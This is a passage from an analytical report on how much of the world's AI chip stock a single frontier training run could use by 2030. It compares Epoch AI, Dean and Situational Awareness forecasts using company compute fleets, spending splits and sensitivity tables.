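A share of 2.5 percent can grow at most 40-fold, and in practice much less. If training compute grows a thousandfold in five years, a stock of chips that grows 2.5-fold a year supplies a factor of about 100. The remaining factor of ten has to come from a larger share or longer runs, and neither can supply it again in the following five years. Once both reach their limits, the compute used in the largest run can grow only as fast as the world's stock of chips. A tenfold increase in training compute takes 17 months at fivefold annual growth and 30 months at 2.5-fold.

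The two parts of the combined share have separate limits. The company share could approach its limit within five years, according to a May 2026 projection by Epoch AI. If OpenAI and Anthropic's compute grew 33 percent faster than the world total, their share of it together would rise from 20 to about 80 percent in that time. Epoch AI calls this a naive illustration and adds that the limit would come sooner if four or five labs were expanding at once.

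Newer growth figures shorten the period. If the stock grows 2.6-fold a year and labs still quadruple their compute every year, their share would rise from 20 to 80 percent in a little over three years, by about the middle of 2029. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic's spending on compute is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. The computing power this money buys is harder to estimate, because better chips lower the price of an operation, while scarcity raised the rental price of a chip by about 30 percent in 2026.

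If the two labs split their 80 percent evenly, each would have 40 percent of the world's chips. One of them would need to put 97 percent of its fleet on a single run to reach the 39 percent share implied by Epoch AI's 2025 growth rates. A 26 percent share would require 65 percent of its fleet, and a 10 percent share would require a quarter. Only the last of these leaves a normal amount of compute for customers and experiments. So consolidation alone cannot provide the higher share the trend requires, even if two companies hold 80 percent of the world's chips.

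Taking chips from other users is also expensive. Cloud companies have committed much of the existing capacity in long-term contracts, and a lab that wants that capacity must buy out the contracts. Anthropic did so in 2026 when it rented all of xAI's Colossus 1, with about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of Colossus 2. Epoch AI reports a price of up to $15 billion a year, more than Anthropic spent on compute in all of 2025.

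Once the labs use up this room, their growth depends directly on chip production. Epoch AI calculates that keeping up fourfold growth would then require AI capex to more than double every year, even after allowing for cheaper computing. If capex were $1 trillion in 2027, only doubling it each year would bring it to $8 trillion in 2030, the same total as in Aschenbrenner's table. If chips become 30 percent more cost-effective each year, spending would have to slightly more than triple annually to sustain fourfold growth in computing power. Capex would then reach about $29 trillion in 2030, roughly a fifth of the world's output. Epoch AI thinks such growth would be feasible only if AI had begun to accelerate the economy dramatically.

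The report does not predict that progress would stop when the rapid scaling of compute at the frontier can no longer continue. Even with flat spending, the stock of compute would grow for years, chips would keep improving, and companies could train new models with the compute they had.

### Longer lead times

In a 2025 essay, Epoch AI argued that growth in labs' own compute would slow before they ran out of chips to take from others, because larger projects have longer lead times. Lead time is the delay between planning an AI project and deploying the resulting model. A lab can rent a few thousand chips almost immediately. Buying tens of thousands takes about half a year, and a data centre costing $3 billion takes one to two years. Projects of $10 billion to $30 billion take two to three years, partly because they may need their own power plants. A $300 billion project would require the chip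 industry to build new factories, which takes four to five years. On average, each tenfold increase in scale adds about a year.

Epoch AI expects investors to fund one expansion, see what the resulting products bring in, and then decide on the next, since nobody knows how much a model a thousand times larger would earn. A longer lead time means a longer wait for that evidence, so the delay matters more than it would if investors committed all the money at once.

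At the time OpenAI was using compute worth more than $15 billion, and the total was growing 2.2-fold a year. At that rate, a trillion-dollar cluster would arrive around 2030, as Aschenbrenner predicted. Epoch AI's adjustment, a delay of one year per factor of ten, moves the date to around 2035. Going from $15 billion to $1 trillion is less than two factors of ten, but the delays accumulate. If each 2.2-fold step takes a third of a year longer than the one before, reaching $1 trillion takes about ten years instead of five.

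The argument applies to a lab's total compute. Epoch AI thought the largest training run could keep growing fivefold a year for another one or two years if labs gave training a larger fraction of their chips. That timing fits a run that starts with 20 to 40 percent of a lab's compute. If the lab's compute grows 2.2-fold a year and its largest run grows fivefold, the run's share has to grow 2.3-fold a year. A run that starts at 40 percent would take up all of the lab's compute in just over a year, and one that starts at 20 percent would do so in two. Cheaper chips would lengthen these times somewhat, because the 2.2 figure measures growth in dollars.

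So far labs have not slowed down. OpenAI quadrupled its computing power in 2025 and planned to triple its spending in 2026. Construction has also been quicker than the essay assumed in at least one large case. The essay gave a date of late 2029 or 2030 for Meta's Hyperion data centre, which Epoch AI now expects to have more than twice the capacity of Colossus 2 by January 2028. Gigawatt sites have taken about two years to build, at the short end of the essay's estimate for projects of that size. The mechanism may still appear at larger scales, where chip factories become the constraint, but labs have had less need to raise the run share than Epoch AI expected.

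Raising the run share by cutting experiments would also mean giving up some algorithmic improvements, which the training trend does not show. Epoch AI warns that when compute grows slowly, labs may struggle to run the experiments that lead to better algorithms. In Dean's forecast, chips move from training to experiments in 2027. From then on, the fivefold trend needs a rising run share while Dean's automation scenario lowers it, so a company that chose experiments would leave the trend even if it had enough chips to stay on it.

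## The shares companies have devoted to their largest runs

Epoch AI's 2024 analysis assumed that the best-supplied developer would have 33 percent of the world's AI chips and use 80 percent of them for one run. Later evidence suggests that no developer came close to both shares in 2024 or 2025. The evidence is better for the first share than for the second, because developers disclose how many chips they have more readily than how they use them.

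### Chips that one developer can use

In September 2026 Epoch AI estimated how much compute five American developers were using in December 2025 for research, training and inference. The last column below shows each estimate as a share of the 16 million H100-equivalents that were probably in operation worldwide.

| Developer | H100-equivalents | 90% interval | Share of chips in operation |
|---|---|---|---|
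| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25 to 2.19 million | 11% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01 to 2.55 million | 10% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84 to 1.72 million | 7% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61 to 1.64 million | 6% |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 million | 0.55 to 0.70 million | 4% |

The five together had 38 percent. With the lower estimate of 12 million chips in operation, OpenAI's share rises to 15 percent, the top of Epoch AI's range of 10 to 15 percent.

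The OpenAI figure is the most reliable because the company disclosed that its data centres had 1.9 gigawatts of capacity at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) explains the conversion into chips, which assumes that OpenAI's fleet has the same mix of models that Nvidia was selling as the fleet grew. A separate calculation from OpenAI's $16.3 billion cloud bill gives almost the same result, 1.64 million. Anthropic's figure is based on a leaked OpenAI memo to investors, which put Anthropic's capacity at 1.4 gigawatts. OpenAI had a motive to make Anthropic look small, and Amazon's Indiana campus alone supplied Anthropic with about 470,000 H100-equivalents, so the true total can't be very far below the estimate.

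Google matters most for the comparison because the 33 percent was its share of chips at the start of 2024. By the end of 2025 it owned about a quarter of the world's total, or 5 million H100-equivalents, of which Epoch AI thinks about 3.4 million were running. Google's chief financial officer has said around half of the company's machine-learning compute goes to Google Cloud. Some of that half runs DeepMind's models, because businesses use Gemini through the cloud service. Some of the other half runs advertising, search and other products. Epoch AI guesses that DeepMind's work takes 35 percent of the cloud half and 57 percent of the rest, which averages to 46 percent of the fleet.

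Those two guesses are uncertain, and DeepMind's part of the fleet could be from 32 to 67 percent. Even so, the top of DeepMind's interval in the table, 2.55 million, is only 16 percent of the chips in operation, half the share Epoch AI assumed in 2024. The share of chips Google owns fell only from a third to a quarter over the period, so most of the difference comes from leaving out chips that DeepMind can't use.

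Ownership figures have probably made the industry look more concentrated than it is. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. But they use much of it to run recommendation systems or rent it to thousands of cloud customers.

Dean based his forecast on use, and it has been much more accurate. His figure for the leading developer was 9 percent. The table gives 11 percent for OpenAI, or just under 10 percent if the denominator is the stock he projected. His figure of 6 percent for Google's AI developers at the end of 2024 was even closer. Epoch AI now estimates that DeepMind had 420,000 H100-equivalents then, which is 6 percent of the 6.7 million sold by that date.

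OpenAI's share of all chips sold has risen, as Dean expected, from roughly 4 or 5 percent at the end of 2023 to 6 percent a year later and 9 percent a year after that. Epoch AI estimates that the company's fleet grew over the same period from 103,000 H100-equivalents to 386,000 and then 1.74 million.

The best new source for 2026 is Anthropic's IPO filing. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, reports that the company spent $5.6 billion on compute in the second quarter. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* puts the third quarter at nearly $10 billion. At $1.20 to $2.00 an hour, which covers typical prices for large contracts in 2024 and 2025, $10 billion would rent 2.2 to 3.7 million H100-equivalents for a quarter. That is 7 to 12 percent of the roughly 30 million probably running at the time.

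The low end would mean that Anthropic's share has hardly changed since the end of 2025, and some recent prices support it. Google agreed to pay SpaceX $920 million a month for 110,000 chips from October, or about $4.50 an hour per H100-equivalent. Anthropic also rents from SpaceX, under deals worth up to $120.5 billion through 2029, so it too may be paying well above $2.00 an hour for some of its chips.

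Anthropic's commitments make a larger share likely later. Forlini puts them at $542 billion to $567 billion. Deals that start in 2026 or 2027 account for $417 billion, and the rest is for capacity that starts between 2028 and 2031. Some of the contracts last 20 years, so the total doesn't give a share for any one year.

### Research and inference

The compute a developer has left after serving customers limits the share it can devote to a single training run. Five sets of accounts give a rough idea of how developers divide their compute between serving customers and other work. MiniMax and Z.ai, both Chinese developers, had to publish their finances when they listed in Hong Kong in January 2026.

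| Company and period | Research and development compute | Inference compute | Research share |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | $1.8 billion | 74% |
| OpenAI, 2025 | about $8 billion | about $8 billion | 50% |
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.1 billion | $2.7 billion | 60% |
| MiniMax, first nine months of 2025 | $142 million | $38 million | 79% |
| Z.ai, first half of 2025 | $183 million | $9 million | 95% |

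The two Chinese companies' figures come from their prospectuses. Anthropic's come from press reports and are less reliable, since Epoch AI worked out the inference cost from a reported profit margin. OpenAI's figures leave out the compute that Microsoft used to run OpenAI's models in its own products. If that compute added 25 percent to the fleet, which Epoch AI treats as a high estimate, research's share of the total in 2025 would have been 40 percent.

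The 2024 analysis fits these numbers fairly well. Its 80 percent for training was close to OpenAI's research share that year, and its theoretical argument that training and inference should cost similar amounts fits 2025 well. Dean's allocation of 28 percent to customers in 2026 looks low compared with the half that OpenAI's customers were already using in 2025, but a research share of 50 to 75 percent would still allow very large runs. The much bigger discrepancy is in how developers divide the research compute.

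### Final runs at OpenAI, MiniMax and Z.ai

Denain and Wu found that final training runs took 9.6 percent of research compute spending at OpenAI, 22.6 percent at MiniMax and 12.3 percent at Z.ai. The rest went to experiments, synthetic data, unreleased models and other research.

The denominators come partly from company disclosures and partly from estimates. OpenAI's is based on investor documents from September 2024 that journalists saw, in which the last quarter of the year was projected. They showed $3 billion for training and a $1 billion charge for research compute, the cost of which OpenAI was spreading over "multiple years". Epoch AI assumed two years, which makes the research compute $2 billion and the total $5 billion. MiniMax's $141 million and Z.ai's $216 million come from their prospectuses, and each covers one year. Z.ai's figure includes only compute bought from other companies,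 so any research on its own machines would make the true percentage lower than 12.3.

For the numerator, Denain and Wu converted the training compute of each released model from FLOP to rental dollars. They matched each year of spending with models released about three months later, because a company pays for a run well before the model comes out.

Utilisation and price are both uncertain, so they ran the conversion 50,000 times with different values. Each time, they used the same price and utilisation rate for all the models, because they thought these depend more on the market and the period than on the model. This choice is sensible, and it widens the ranges because errors in the price no longer cancel out across models.

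MiniMax's result depends heavily on a single video model, Hailuo 02. The company didn't publish the model's training compute, but Denain and Wu estimate that training cost $18 million, with a range of $5 million to $51 million. That is about 40 percent of MiniMax's spending on final runs. Without the Hailuo models, MiniMax's figure drops to 12.2 percent (range 6.4 to 23.5). Denain and Wu consider this too low because the denominator still includes the cost of Hailuo research.

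Reinforcement learning is another weak point. The study's main text assumes that reinforcement learning uses 5 to 20 percent of a chip's peak speed, while the appendix gives 1 to 10 percent. The midpoints differ by a factor of three, and so would the cost of the same amount of reinforcement learning. The discrepancy hardly matters for models trained mostly on text, but it will matter more as developers put more compute into reinforcement learning.

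A final run's share of spending also differs from its share of FLOP, because experiments probably use chips less efficiently than final runs do. If experiments achieved half the utilisation of the final run, a final run with 10 percent of the spending would perform 18 percent of the FLOP. The spending share is more useful for the identity, because its run share counts chips and utilisation enters the calculation separately.

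OpenAI spent more than 20 times as much on research compute as either of the other two companies, but all three gave less than a quarter of their research compute spending to final runs. Denain and Wu had expected companies behind the frontier to have higher ratios because they can copy methods that others have already tested. MiniMax's ratio fits that idea, but Z.ai's doesn't. If the idea is right, the company that trains the largest model of 2030 will have the most experiments to pay for, and OpenAI's 10 percent is a better guide to its ratio than MiniMax's 23 percent.

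### The largest runs, counted in chips

OpenAI's 9.6 percent covers several models, including GPT-4o, the video generator Sora Turbo and OpenAI's first reasoning model. GPT-4.5 was by far the largest. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI trained it on 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days, probably between May and September 2024. The middle of those ranges is about 63,000 chips for four months, which would cost roughly $390 million at $2.10 an hour per chip. GPT-4.5 therefore accounted for about four-fifths of the final-run spending, or 6 percent of OpenAI's total compute spending that year.

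GPT-4.5's share is higher when measured in chip-hours instead of dollars. OpenAI's fleet averaged about 210,000 H100-equivalents over 2024, and GPT-4.5 would have used about 10 percent of their time. The two shares differ because OpenAI's $6.8 billion bill, spread over that fleet, comes to about $3.60 per chip-hour, well above the $1.50 to $3.00 that Epoch AI used to price the run. Either the fleet was larger than the power figures suggest (the bill alone would imply about 506,000 H100-equivalents at the end of the year instead of 386,000), or OpenAI was paying for more than chip time. A range of 6 to 10 percent of the year's compute for GPT-4.5 allows for both possibilities.

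Chip counts also show what share of a developer's compute a run uses while it is under way, which the spending study does not measure. In the table, "fleet" means the developer's own compute at about the time of the run. The last column instead uses all chips sold worldwide by then.

| Run | Chips in the run | Developer's fleet | Run share | Share of world chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | 40,000 to 100,000 | about 200,000 | 20 to 50% | 1 to 2.5% |
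| Llama 4 Behemoth | 32,000 | about 250,000 | 13% | 0.5% |
| Grok 4 | up to 200,000 | about 250,000 | up to 80% | up to 2% |

Behemoth was the largest run Meta disclosed in 2025, though Meta never released the model. Epoch AI attributes 250,000 H100-equivalents to Meta's AI researchers at the end of 2024. Meta as a whole owned more than 700,000, and the run would have used under 5 percent of that total.

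The Grok 4 row is an upper limit. xAI had 200,000 chips in its Colossus 1 data centre from February 2025 and perhaps 50,000 H100-equivalents elsewhere. If it used the whole site for Grok 4, the run would have taken about ten weeks at 40 percent utilisation and used 80 percent of the company's compute, the share that Epoch AI's 2024 analysis assumed. xAI may have done something like this. But its whole fleet was less than 3 percent of the world's chips, so the run would have used about 2 percent of the world total.

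The 2024 analysis combined Google's chip ownership with a share of chips for one training run that looks realistic only for a much smaller company. A developer with one dominant cluster and few customers can use most of its chips to train a single model. OpenAI had a larger fleet, but it also had to serve hundreds of millions of people and run many more experiments.

### The combined share

For OpenAI, the three measured fractions multiply to

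**12% × 50% × 10% = 0.6%**

Multiplying a company's share of the world's chips by the part of its compute that goes to research, and then by the part of that research compute that goes to final runs, gives the fraction of a year's world compute that its final runs receive. If this compute were used over three months, it would take 2.4 percent of the world's chips during the run, about a tenth of the 26 percent in the 2024 analysis. The 2.4 percent figure is close to the 2.5 percent that Epoch AI gave for frontier runs in 2025, although the two may rely on some of the same estimates.

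The calculation mixes years. The 12 percent chip share is from the end of 2025, when OpenAI's share was at its highest, the 50 percent research share is for all of 2025, and the 10 percent final-run share is for 2024. In 2024, OpenAI had about 5 percent of the chips, spent 74 percent of its compute budget on research and gave 9.6 percent of that to final runs. These figures put final runs at 0.36 percent of the year's compute, or 1.4 percent of three months' compute if they were all done in that time. The chip count for GPT-4.5 directly gives 1 to 2.5 percent, so the two methods agree about as well as such rough data allow.

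The 10 percent covers several models, so treating it as one run makes the result too high, but only by about a fifth if the other models together cost what they did in 2024. Three months is also somewhat short for GPT-4.5, and a longer run would need fewer chips at once. However, pricing the final runs at the rate OpenAI seems to have paid for the rest of its compute would raise the 10 percent to about 16. Using MiniMax's 22.6 percent instead would bring the combined share to about 5 percent, the highest these data reasonably support.

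The spending data are hard to reconcile with a single run using 80 percent of the chips at a company like OpenAI. Using 80 percent of a fleet for four months would take about 27 percent of the year's compute, ignoring growth in the fleet. GPT-4.5 took 6 to 10 percent. OpenAI could have trained it on 80 percent of its chips, but the run would then have lasted only four to six weeks.

### Whether past shares are a guide to 2030

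Companies choose the run share, so a low share in the past doesn't rule out a higher one later. OpenAI used perhaps 30 percent of its chips for GPT-4.5 during the run. Its entire December 2025 fleet could have performed about 5e27 FLOP in a three-month run, ten times the compute of Grok 4. Some companies also have enough of their compute at one site to make a higher share practical. The Indiana campus held about 40 percent of Anthropic's compute at the end of 2025, and a developer with a site that large doesn't need to spread a run over several regions.

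The companies best placed to devote a large share of their chips to one training run have mostly used them for other things. Meta built a cluster of 100,000 H100s in late 2024, about 15 percent of its AI compute, and then trained Behemoth on a third as many. SpaceX had about 1.4 million H100-equivalents at its two Colossus sites by mid-2026, but it agreed to rent chips to Google and the start-up Reflection AI, in addition to its deal with Anthropic.

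A lab that moved its inference chips to a training run for several months would lose the revenue they bring in and send its customers to competitors. Anthropic took in $11.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026, a little over two dollars for every dollar it spent on compute, as Forlini notes. Customers used only part of that compute, so each dollar spent on inference earned more than two dollars. A lab could more easily stop experiments, because the loss would be harder to see, but its next model depends on them.

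Reinforcement learning could change the ratio in either direction. Epoch AI attributes the small size of GPT-5's final run to a shift towards this later stage of training, which OpenAI had not yet learned to scale up and, because of market competition, did not have time to. It predicted that OpenAI would return to larger runs with its next flagship model once it had worked out how to scale reinforcement learning. Because reinforcement learning has low utilisation, a run that relied on it could also occupy a large share of a fleet without performing an unusual number of operations. The run share would then rise much more than training compute.

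According to Epoch AI, the value of the coding agents that OpenAI's researchers use has been doubling roughly every month. Much of this use is inference that a developer would count as research. If it keeps growing, final runs will get a smaller share of the research budget even if their size doesn't change. Dean also predicted a smaller share for 2027, but he expected experiments to take most of the compute.

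Public data on closed models are thin after early 2025, which makes any of this hard to test. If final runs still took 10 percent of OpenAI's research spending in 2025, they cost about $800 million, enough for roughly 4e26 FLOP at 30 percent utilisation. That would be slightly less than Grok 4 used, and it is consistent with Lifland and Kokotajlo's guess that no company had gone far beyond GPT-4.5. But the calculation assumes the 10 percent share, which is the number in doubt, so this agreement is weak evidence.

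Denain and Wu hoped that share offerings by OpenAI, SpaceX and Anthropic would supply better figures. SpaceX's filing has helped with the company share, because it gives the power capacity of the company's data centres. It also reports $1.176 billion of AI research and development spending in 2024, but that figure includes salaries and work on the social network X. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) gives Anthropic's cost for the first half of 2026, which was almost four times that of a year earlier, but doesn't separate training from serving customers. Epoch AI's only ratio for a frontier developer still dates from 2024, when OpenAI's fleet was less than a quarter of its size a year later.

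## How much the 2030 figure changes when the share changes

The forecasts define the share differently. In 2024 Epoch AI gave a fraction of the world's AI chips. The tables in Situational Awareness imply a fraction of one year's spending, and Dean multiplies a company's fraction of the world's chips by the fraction of the company's chips used for the run. This section converts each figure to the combined share, which is the fraction of the installed stock of chips used for one run while it lasts. It then calculates training compute from each share using the same assumptions about 2030, so any differences come from the share alone.

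### Every share as a fraction of the installed stock

Epoch AI's 2024 analysis applies its 26 percent share to all the AI chips in the world when estimating chips, but only to data centres in the United States when estimating power. Only the power estimate therefore needs converting to a global share. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, 72 percent of the AI compute sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States. If that were still true in 2030, 26 percent of American capacity would be about 19 percent of the world's.

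The 12.5 percent in Situational Awareness is a share of one year's investment, so converting it to a share of the total stock of computing power depends on how fast that stock grows. Aschenbrenner assumes that investment doubles every year and that a dollar buys about 35 percent more computing power each year, so purchases of computing power grow 2.7-fold a year. The stock then grows at the same rate, and the latest year's chips make up 1.7/2.7, or 63 percent, of it. The cluster therefore has 63 percent of 12.5 percent, or about 8 percent, of the stock. His figures for chip shipments grow only about twofold a year, which would reduce the cluster's share to 6 percent.

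His power figures give 21 percent. Read literally, the table compares the cluster's power with all the power AI uses, including by old chips, so 21 percent is already a share of the stock. If, as seems likely, he calculated the power column from the year's shipments, the same conversion reduces the share to 13 percent. The comparison below uses 8 percent and 21 percent, the literal readings of his dollar and power figures.

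Dean's combined share, which peaks at 5 percent for Agent-2, also needs no conversion. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* gives the lowest forecast value, 2.5 percent for frontier runs in 2025, and the chip counts for GPT-4.5 and Grok 4 support it. Neither Dean nor Epoch AI proposed these shares for 2030, but applying them to that year shows how large the biggest run would be if the share stayed the same.

### A common picture of 2030

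Suppose the world has 1 billion H100-equivalents in operation at the end of 2030. Epoch AI estimates that there were 16 million at the end of 2025, and growth of 2.3-fold a year would bring that to about 1 billion in five years. The stock is currently growing about 2.6-fold a year, so this allows for some slowing. If it grew 2.6-fold in 2026, it would have to grow only 2.2-fold a year after that. Dean's figure of 100 million for the end of 2027 would become 1.1 billion by the end of 2030 at his growth rate of 2.25-fold a year, although he expects growth to slow after 2027.

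Suppose also that the largest run lasts four months, near the geometric mean of Epoch AI's range of two to nine months, and that its chips achieve 40 percent of their 16-bit speed. Over four months, or 10.5 million seconds, each H100-equivalent performs 4.2e21 FLOP. One percent of the stock is 10 million H100-equivalents, which together perform 4.2e28 FLOP. The last column of the table shows how long training compute, growing fourfold a year, would take to make up the difference from the 26 percent run.

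| Combined share | Origin | H100-equivalents in the run | Training compute | Time behind the 26% run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 39% | Epoch AI 2025, if runs grow a thousandfold | 390 million | 1.6e30 | 4 months ahead |
| 26% | Epoch AI 2024 | 260 million | 1.1e30 | none |
| 21% | Situational Awareness, from power | 210 million | 9e29 | 2 months |
| 8% | Situational Awareness, from investment | 80 million | 3.4e29 | 10 months |
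| 5% | Dean, Agent-2 | 50 million | 2.1e29 | 14 months |
| 2.5% | Epoch AI 2025, runs of that year | 25 million | 1.1e29 | 20 months |

With Dean's share, the run is about 2e29 FLOP, Epoch AI's 2024 headline figure. With the 2.5 percent share, it is about 1e29, Epoch AI's 2025 figure. These matches depend on the stock of 1 billion, which makes up for a smaller share because it is well above the 385 million that Epoch AI's 2024 assumptions imply and the 600 million in its 2025 report.

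Training compute is proportional to the share, so the roughly tenfold gap between 26 and 2.5 percent means a roughly tenfold gap in compute. That equals 1.7 years of growth at fourfold a year, or 1.4 years at fivefold. These conversions may understate the gap. If the share stayed at 2.5 percent and runs stayed at four months, training compute would grow only as fast as the stock, at 2.3-fold a year, and a tenfold increase would take 2.8 years.

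Near the top of the table, the run's compute may also stop rising in proportion to its share of spending. At the 425 watts per H100-equivalent that Epoch AI expected for 2030, a run with a 26 percent share would draw 110 gigawatts. Epoch AI expected a single campus to have at most 5 gigawatts, so the run would have to span at least 20 sites. These sites must exchange their updates to the model after each batch of data. Epoch AI calculated that with a single 2024 network switch, each exchange would take about five seconds for a model with 16 trillion parameters. At that speed, a 300-day run could reach only 3e28 FLOP.

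Epoch AI thought companies could install enough switches and fibre by 2030 to raise the limit to between 3e29 and 2e31 FLOP. Extra fibre would be cheap next to a cluster costing hundreds of billions of dollars. A four-month run allows fewer exchanges than a 300-day run, so its limit would be lower. Runs with 21 or 26 percent of the chips could exceed the low end of the range by a wide margin. A run with 5 percent would be much less likely to exceed it and would need only about 21 gigawatts.

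### Stock growth, run length and utilisation

The other inputs are uncertain too, so the table varies them one at a time. For each change, it gives the training compute of a run that uses 5 percent of the stock, and the share a run would need to reach 2e29 FLOP.

| Assumption changed | Training compute at a 5% share | Share needed for 2e29 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.1e29 | 4.8% |
| Two-month run | 1.1e29 | 9.5% |
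| Nine-month run | 4.7e29 | 2.1% |
| Stock of 660 million | 1.4e29 | 7.2% |
| Stock of 3.9 billion | 8.2e29 | 1.2% |
| Utilisation of 20% | 1.1e29 | 9.5% |
| Utilisation of 60% | 3.2e29 | 3.2% |
| 8-bit arithmetic | 4.2e29 | 2.4% |

The larger stock assumes that 16 million H100-equivalents triple every year for five years, the growth rate that Epoch AI estimates for 2025. It would make the run nearly four times as large. But 3.9 billion H100-equivalents would draw about 1,650 gigawatts, and all the power plants in the United States had a capacity of about 1,200 gigawatts when Epoch AI wrote its 2024 analysis. Tripling every year until 2030 would therefore require very fast construction and chips much more efficient than Epoch AI expected.

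The smaller stock comes from extending Dean's forecast to 2030. Dean expects wafer supply to slow growth in chip production to 1.25-fold a year after 2027. If chips kept improving 1.35-fold a year, production would rise from 60 million H100-equivalents in 2027 to about 290 million in 2030, and the stock would reach 660 million. That stock would draw about 280 gigawatts, close to the AI Futures Project's revised 2030 forecast of 300. Using it instead of 1 billion chips would lower every figure in the first table by about a third.

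The phrase "in 2030" is also ambiguous. At 2.3-fold annual growth, the stock is about 450 million at the start of the year and 1 billion at the end. Two forecasters who agree on every input could therefore differ by a factor of 2.3 if one means January and the other means December. That factor is nearly as large as the ratio between Aschenbrenner's 21 and 8 percent.

Lengthening the run from two months to nine multiplies the 2030 figure by 4.5, less than the nearly sixfold difference between the smaller and larger stocks. In the common picture, the run is much shorter than the nine-month limit that Epoch AI expects runs to reach around 2027, because developers that compete by releasing new models every few months have a reason to stop sooner.

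Lower utilisation can offset the speed gained from lower-precision arithmetic. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) assumes utilisation of 20 to 60 percent and notes that its starting speed could represent 16-bit training at 50 percent utilisation or 8-bit training at 25 percent. A run that switched to 8-bit numbers but halved its utilisation would do the same number of operations, so doubling the figures for 8-bit arithmetic would be a mistake unless the developer also kept utilisation up.

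None of these inputs alone changes training compute as much as the share does. A 26 percent run that lasts two months performs 5.5e29 FLOP, while a 2.5 percent run that lasts nine months performs 2.4e29. A 26 percent run with the smaller stock also performs more than a 2.5 percent run with the larger stock, 7e29 FLOP compared with 4e29. Changing both inputs together can reverse the order. A 2.5 percent run that had the larger stock and lasted nine months would perform about 9e29 FLOP, more than a 26 percent run would in four months with the smaller stock.

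The growth rate of the stock would matter as much as the share if forecasters disagreed about it enough. Over five years, a tenfold difference in the stock requires annual growth rates that differ by a factor of 1.6, such as 2.3-fold and 3.6-fold. Epoch AI's Nvidia data show 2.3-fold growth a year, and its later count of all major designers shows 3.3-fold. These rates differ by less than a factor of 1.6, but they would still put the 2030 stock at 1 billion and 6 billion, respectively. Physical limits do more than the historical data to rule out the higher figure.

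### Epoch AI's 2024 model with a wider range of shares

In Epoch AI's 2024 model, the share hardly affects the result because Epoch AI considered only a 2.5-fold range of shares, while training compute under the chip constraint has a 50-fold range. This doesn't show that the share is unimportant, since a wider range of shares would have a larger effect.

If the range for the share were 2 to 40 percent, with the low end reflecting runs like GPT-4.5, the middle estimate for training compute would fall from 9e29 to about 3e29 FLOP, and its range would widen from 50-fold to about 130-fold. The chance that the chip supply is enough for the 2e29 run would fall from about 84 percent to about 60 percent. These figures assume that every input follows a lognormal distribution (a bell curve on a logarithmic scale) and that the share is independent of the others. They are rough, since Epoch AI used more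 flexible distributions and linked several inputs, but they show how much the narrow range for the share contributed to confidence in the original result.

One of those links seems to have the wrong sign. Epoch AI gave run length and growth in chip production a correlation of plus 0.5, explaining that developers will train for longer if chips are scarce. That reasoning implies a negative correlation. The link between run length and growth in power capacity has the same problem. The positive correlation widens the range of training compute because long runs coincide with plentiful chips, whereas under a negative one longer runs would partly compensate for a shortage. A developer could also respond to a shortage by raising the run's share, which the model leaves out.

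#### The lowest share that still allows 2e29 FLOP

Epoch AI's median run of 9e29 FLOP uses 26 percent of the projected chip stock, so a run of 2e29 FLOP would need only about 6 percent. Dean's 5 percent share would fall just short, but lengthening the run from a little over four months to six would make up the difference. Without that extension, the 2.5 percent share would allow a run of about 9e28 FLOP.

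The 6 percent break-even share is a central estimate that depends heavily on chip production. At the high end of Epoch AI's range, where the median share allows 5e30 FLOP, about 1 percent of the stock would be enough for the trend run. At the low end, the same run would need about 52 percent, more than any company is likely to get.

Power leaves much less room for the share to fall. The trend run needs 6 of the 30 gigawatts that Epoch AI expected American AI data centres to have, or 20 percent. Epoch AI's central share of 26 percent is above that, but the low end of its range, 16 percent, is below it. At 16 percent, the run would get 4.8 gigawatts and perform about 1.6e29 FLOP in seven months. At 5 percent it would get 1.5 gigawatts and perform 5e28 FLOP, and at 2.5 percent it would get 0.75 gigawatts and perform 2.5e28.

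In Epoch AI's model, the run would not shrink that far, because a single campus would have enough power for a larger one. A campus of 1 to 5 gigawatts could support a run of 1e28 to 3e29 FLOP, depending on the length of the run and other assumptions. The geometric mean of that range is about 5e28. So if the share fell from 26 to 2.5 percent, the estimate would fall to roughly a quarter of the trend run instead of an eighth. That difference is equivalent to about half a year of growth at a fourfold annual rate.

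This floor, which the chip estimate lacks, is also an assumption about the share. A 1-gigawatt campus is 3 percent of 30 gigawatts, and a 5-gigawatt campus is 17 percent. Using the campus figure assumes that one developer would devote the whole site to a single run. xAI may have done this with Grok 4 at Colossus 1, but companies now share some of the largest sites, including Colossus 2. If the run got half of a 2-gigawatt campus, the floor would drop to about 3 percent of American AI power.

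The 30-gigawatt figure now looks far too low. AI data centres worldwide had about that much capacity at the start of 2026, according to *Europe 2031*, and the American part was probably over 20 gigawatts. If worldwide capacity reaches 300 gigawatts in 2030 with 70 percent of it in the United States, the 6 gigawatts of the trend run would be about 3 percent of the American total. The break-even share would then fall from 20 percent to 3, even if assumptions about how developers use their chips stayed the same. Under that forecast, a lab could keep most of its power for customers and experiments and still train a model with 2e29 FLOP.

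### Two routes to 2e29 FLOP

Epoch AI's headline figure is 2e29 FLOP. A cluster 10,000 times the size of GPT-4's would also reach about 2e29 FLOP if the run lasted as long as GPT-4's. Epoch AI expected its 2e29 run to need 6 gigawatts, while Situational Awareness puts the cluster at 100 gigawatts.

| | Epoch AI, 2024 | Situational Awareness |
|---|---|---|
| H100-equivalents in the run | 16 million | 100 million |
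| Peak speed of each | 2e15 (8-bit) | 1e15 (16-bit) |
| Utilisation | 40% | 30%, if like GPT-4's |
| Length of the run | six months | 77 days, if like GPT-4's |
| Power per H100-equivalent | about 425 watts | 1,000 watts |
| Power for the run | 6 gigawatts | 100 gigawatts |
| Total AI power in 2030 | 30 gigawatts (United States) | 485 gigawatts |
| Run's share of that power | 20% | 21% |
| AI chips in 2030 | about 385 million | about 485 million |
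| Run's share of those chips | 4% | 21% |

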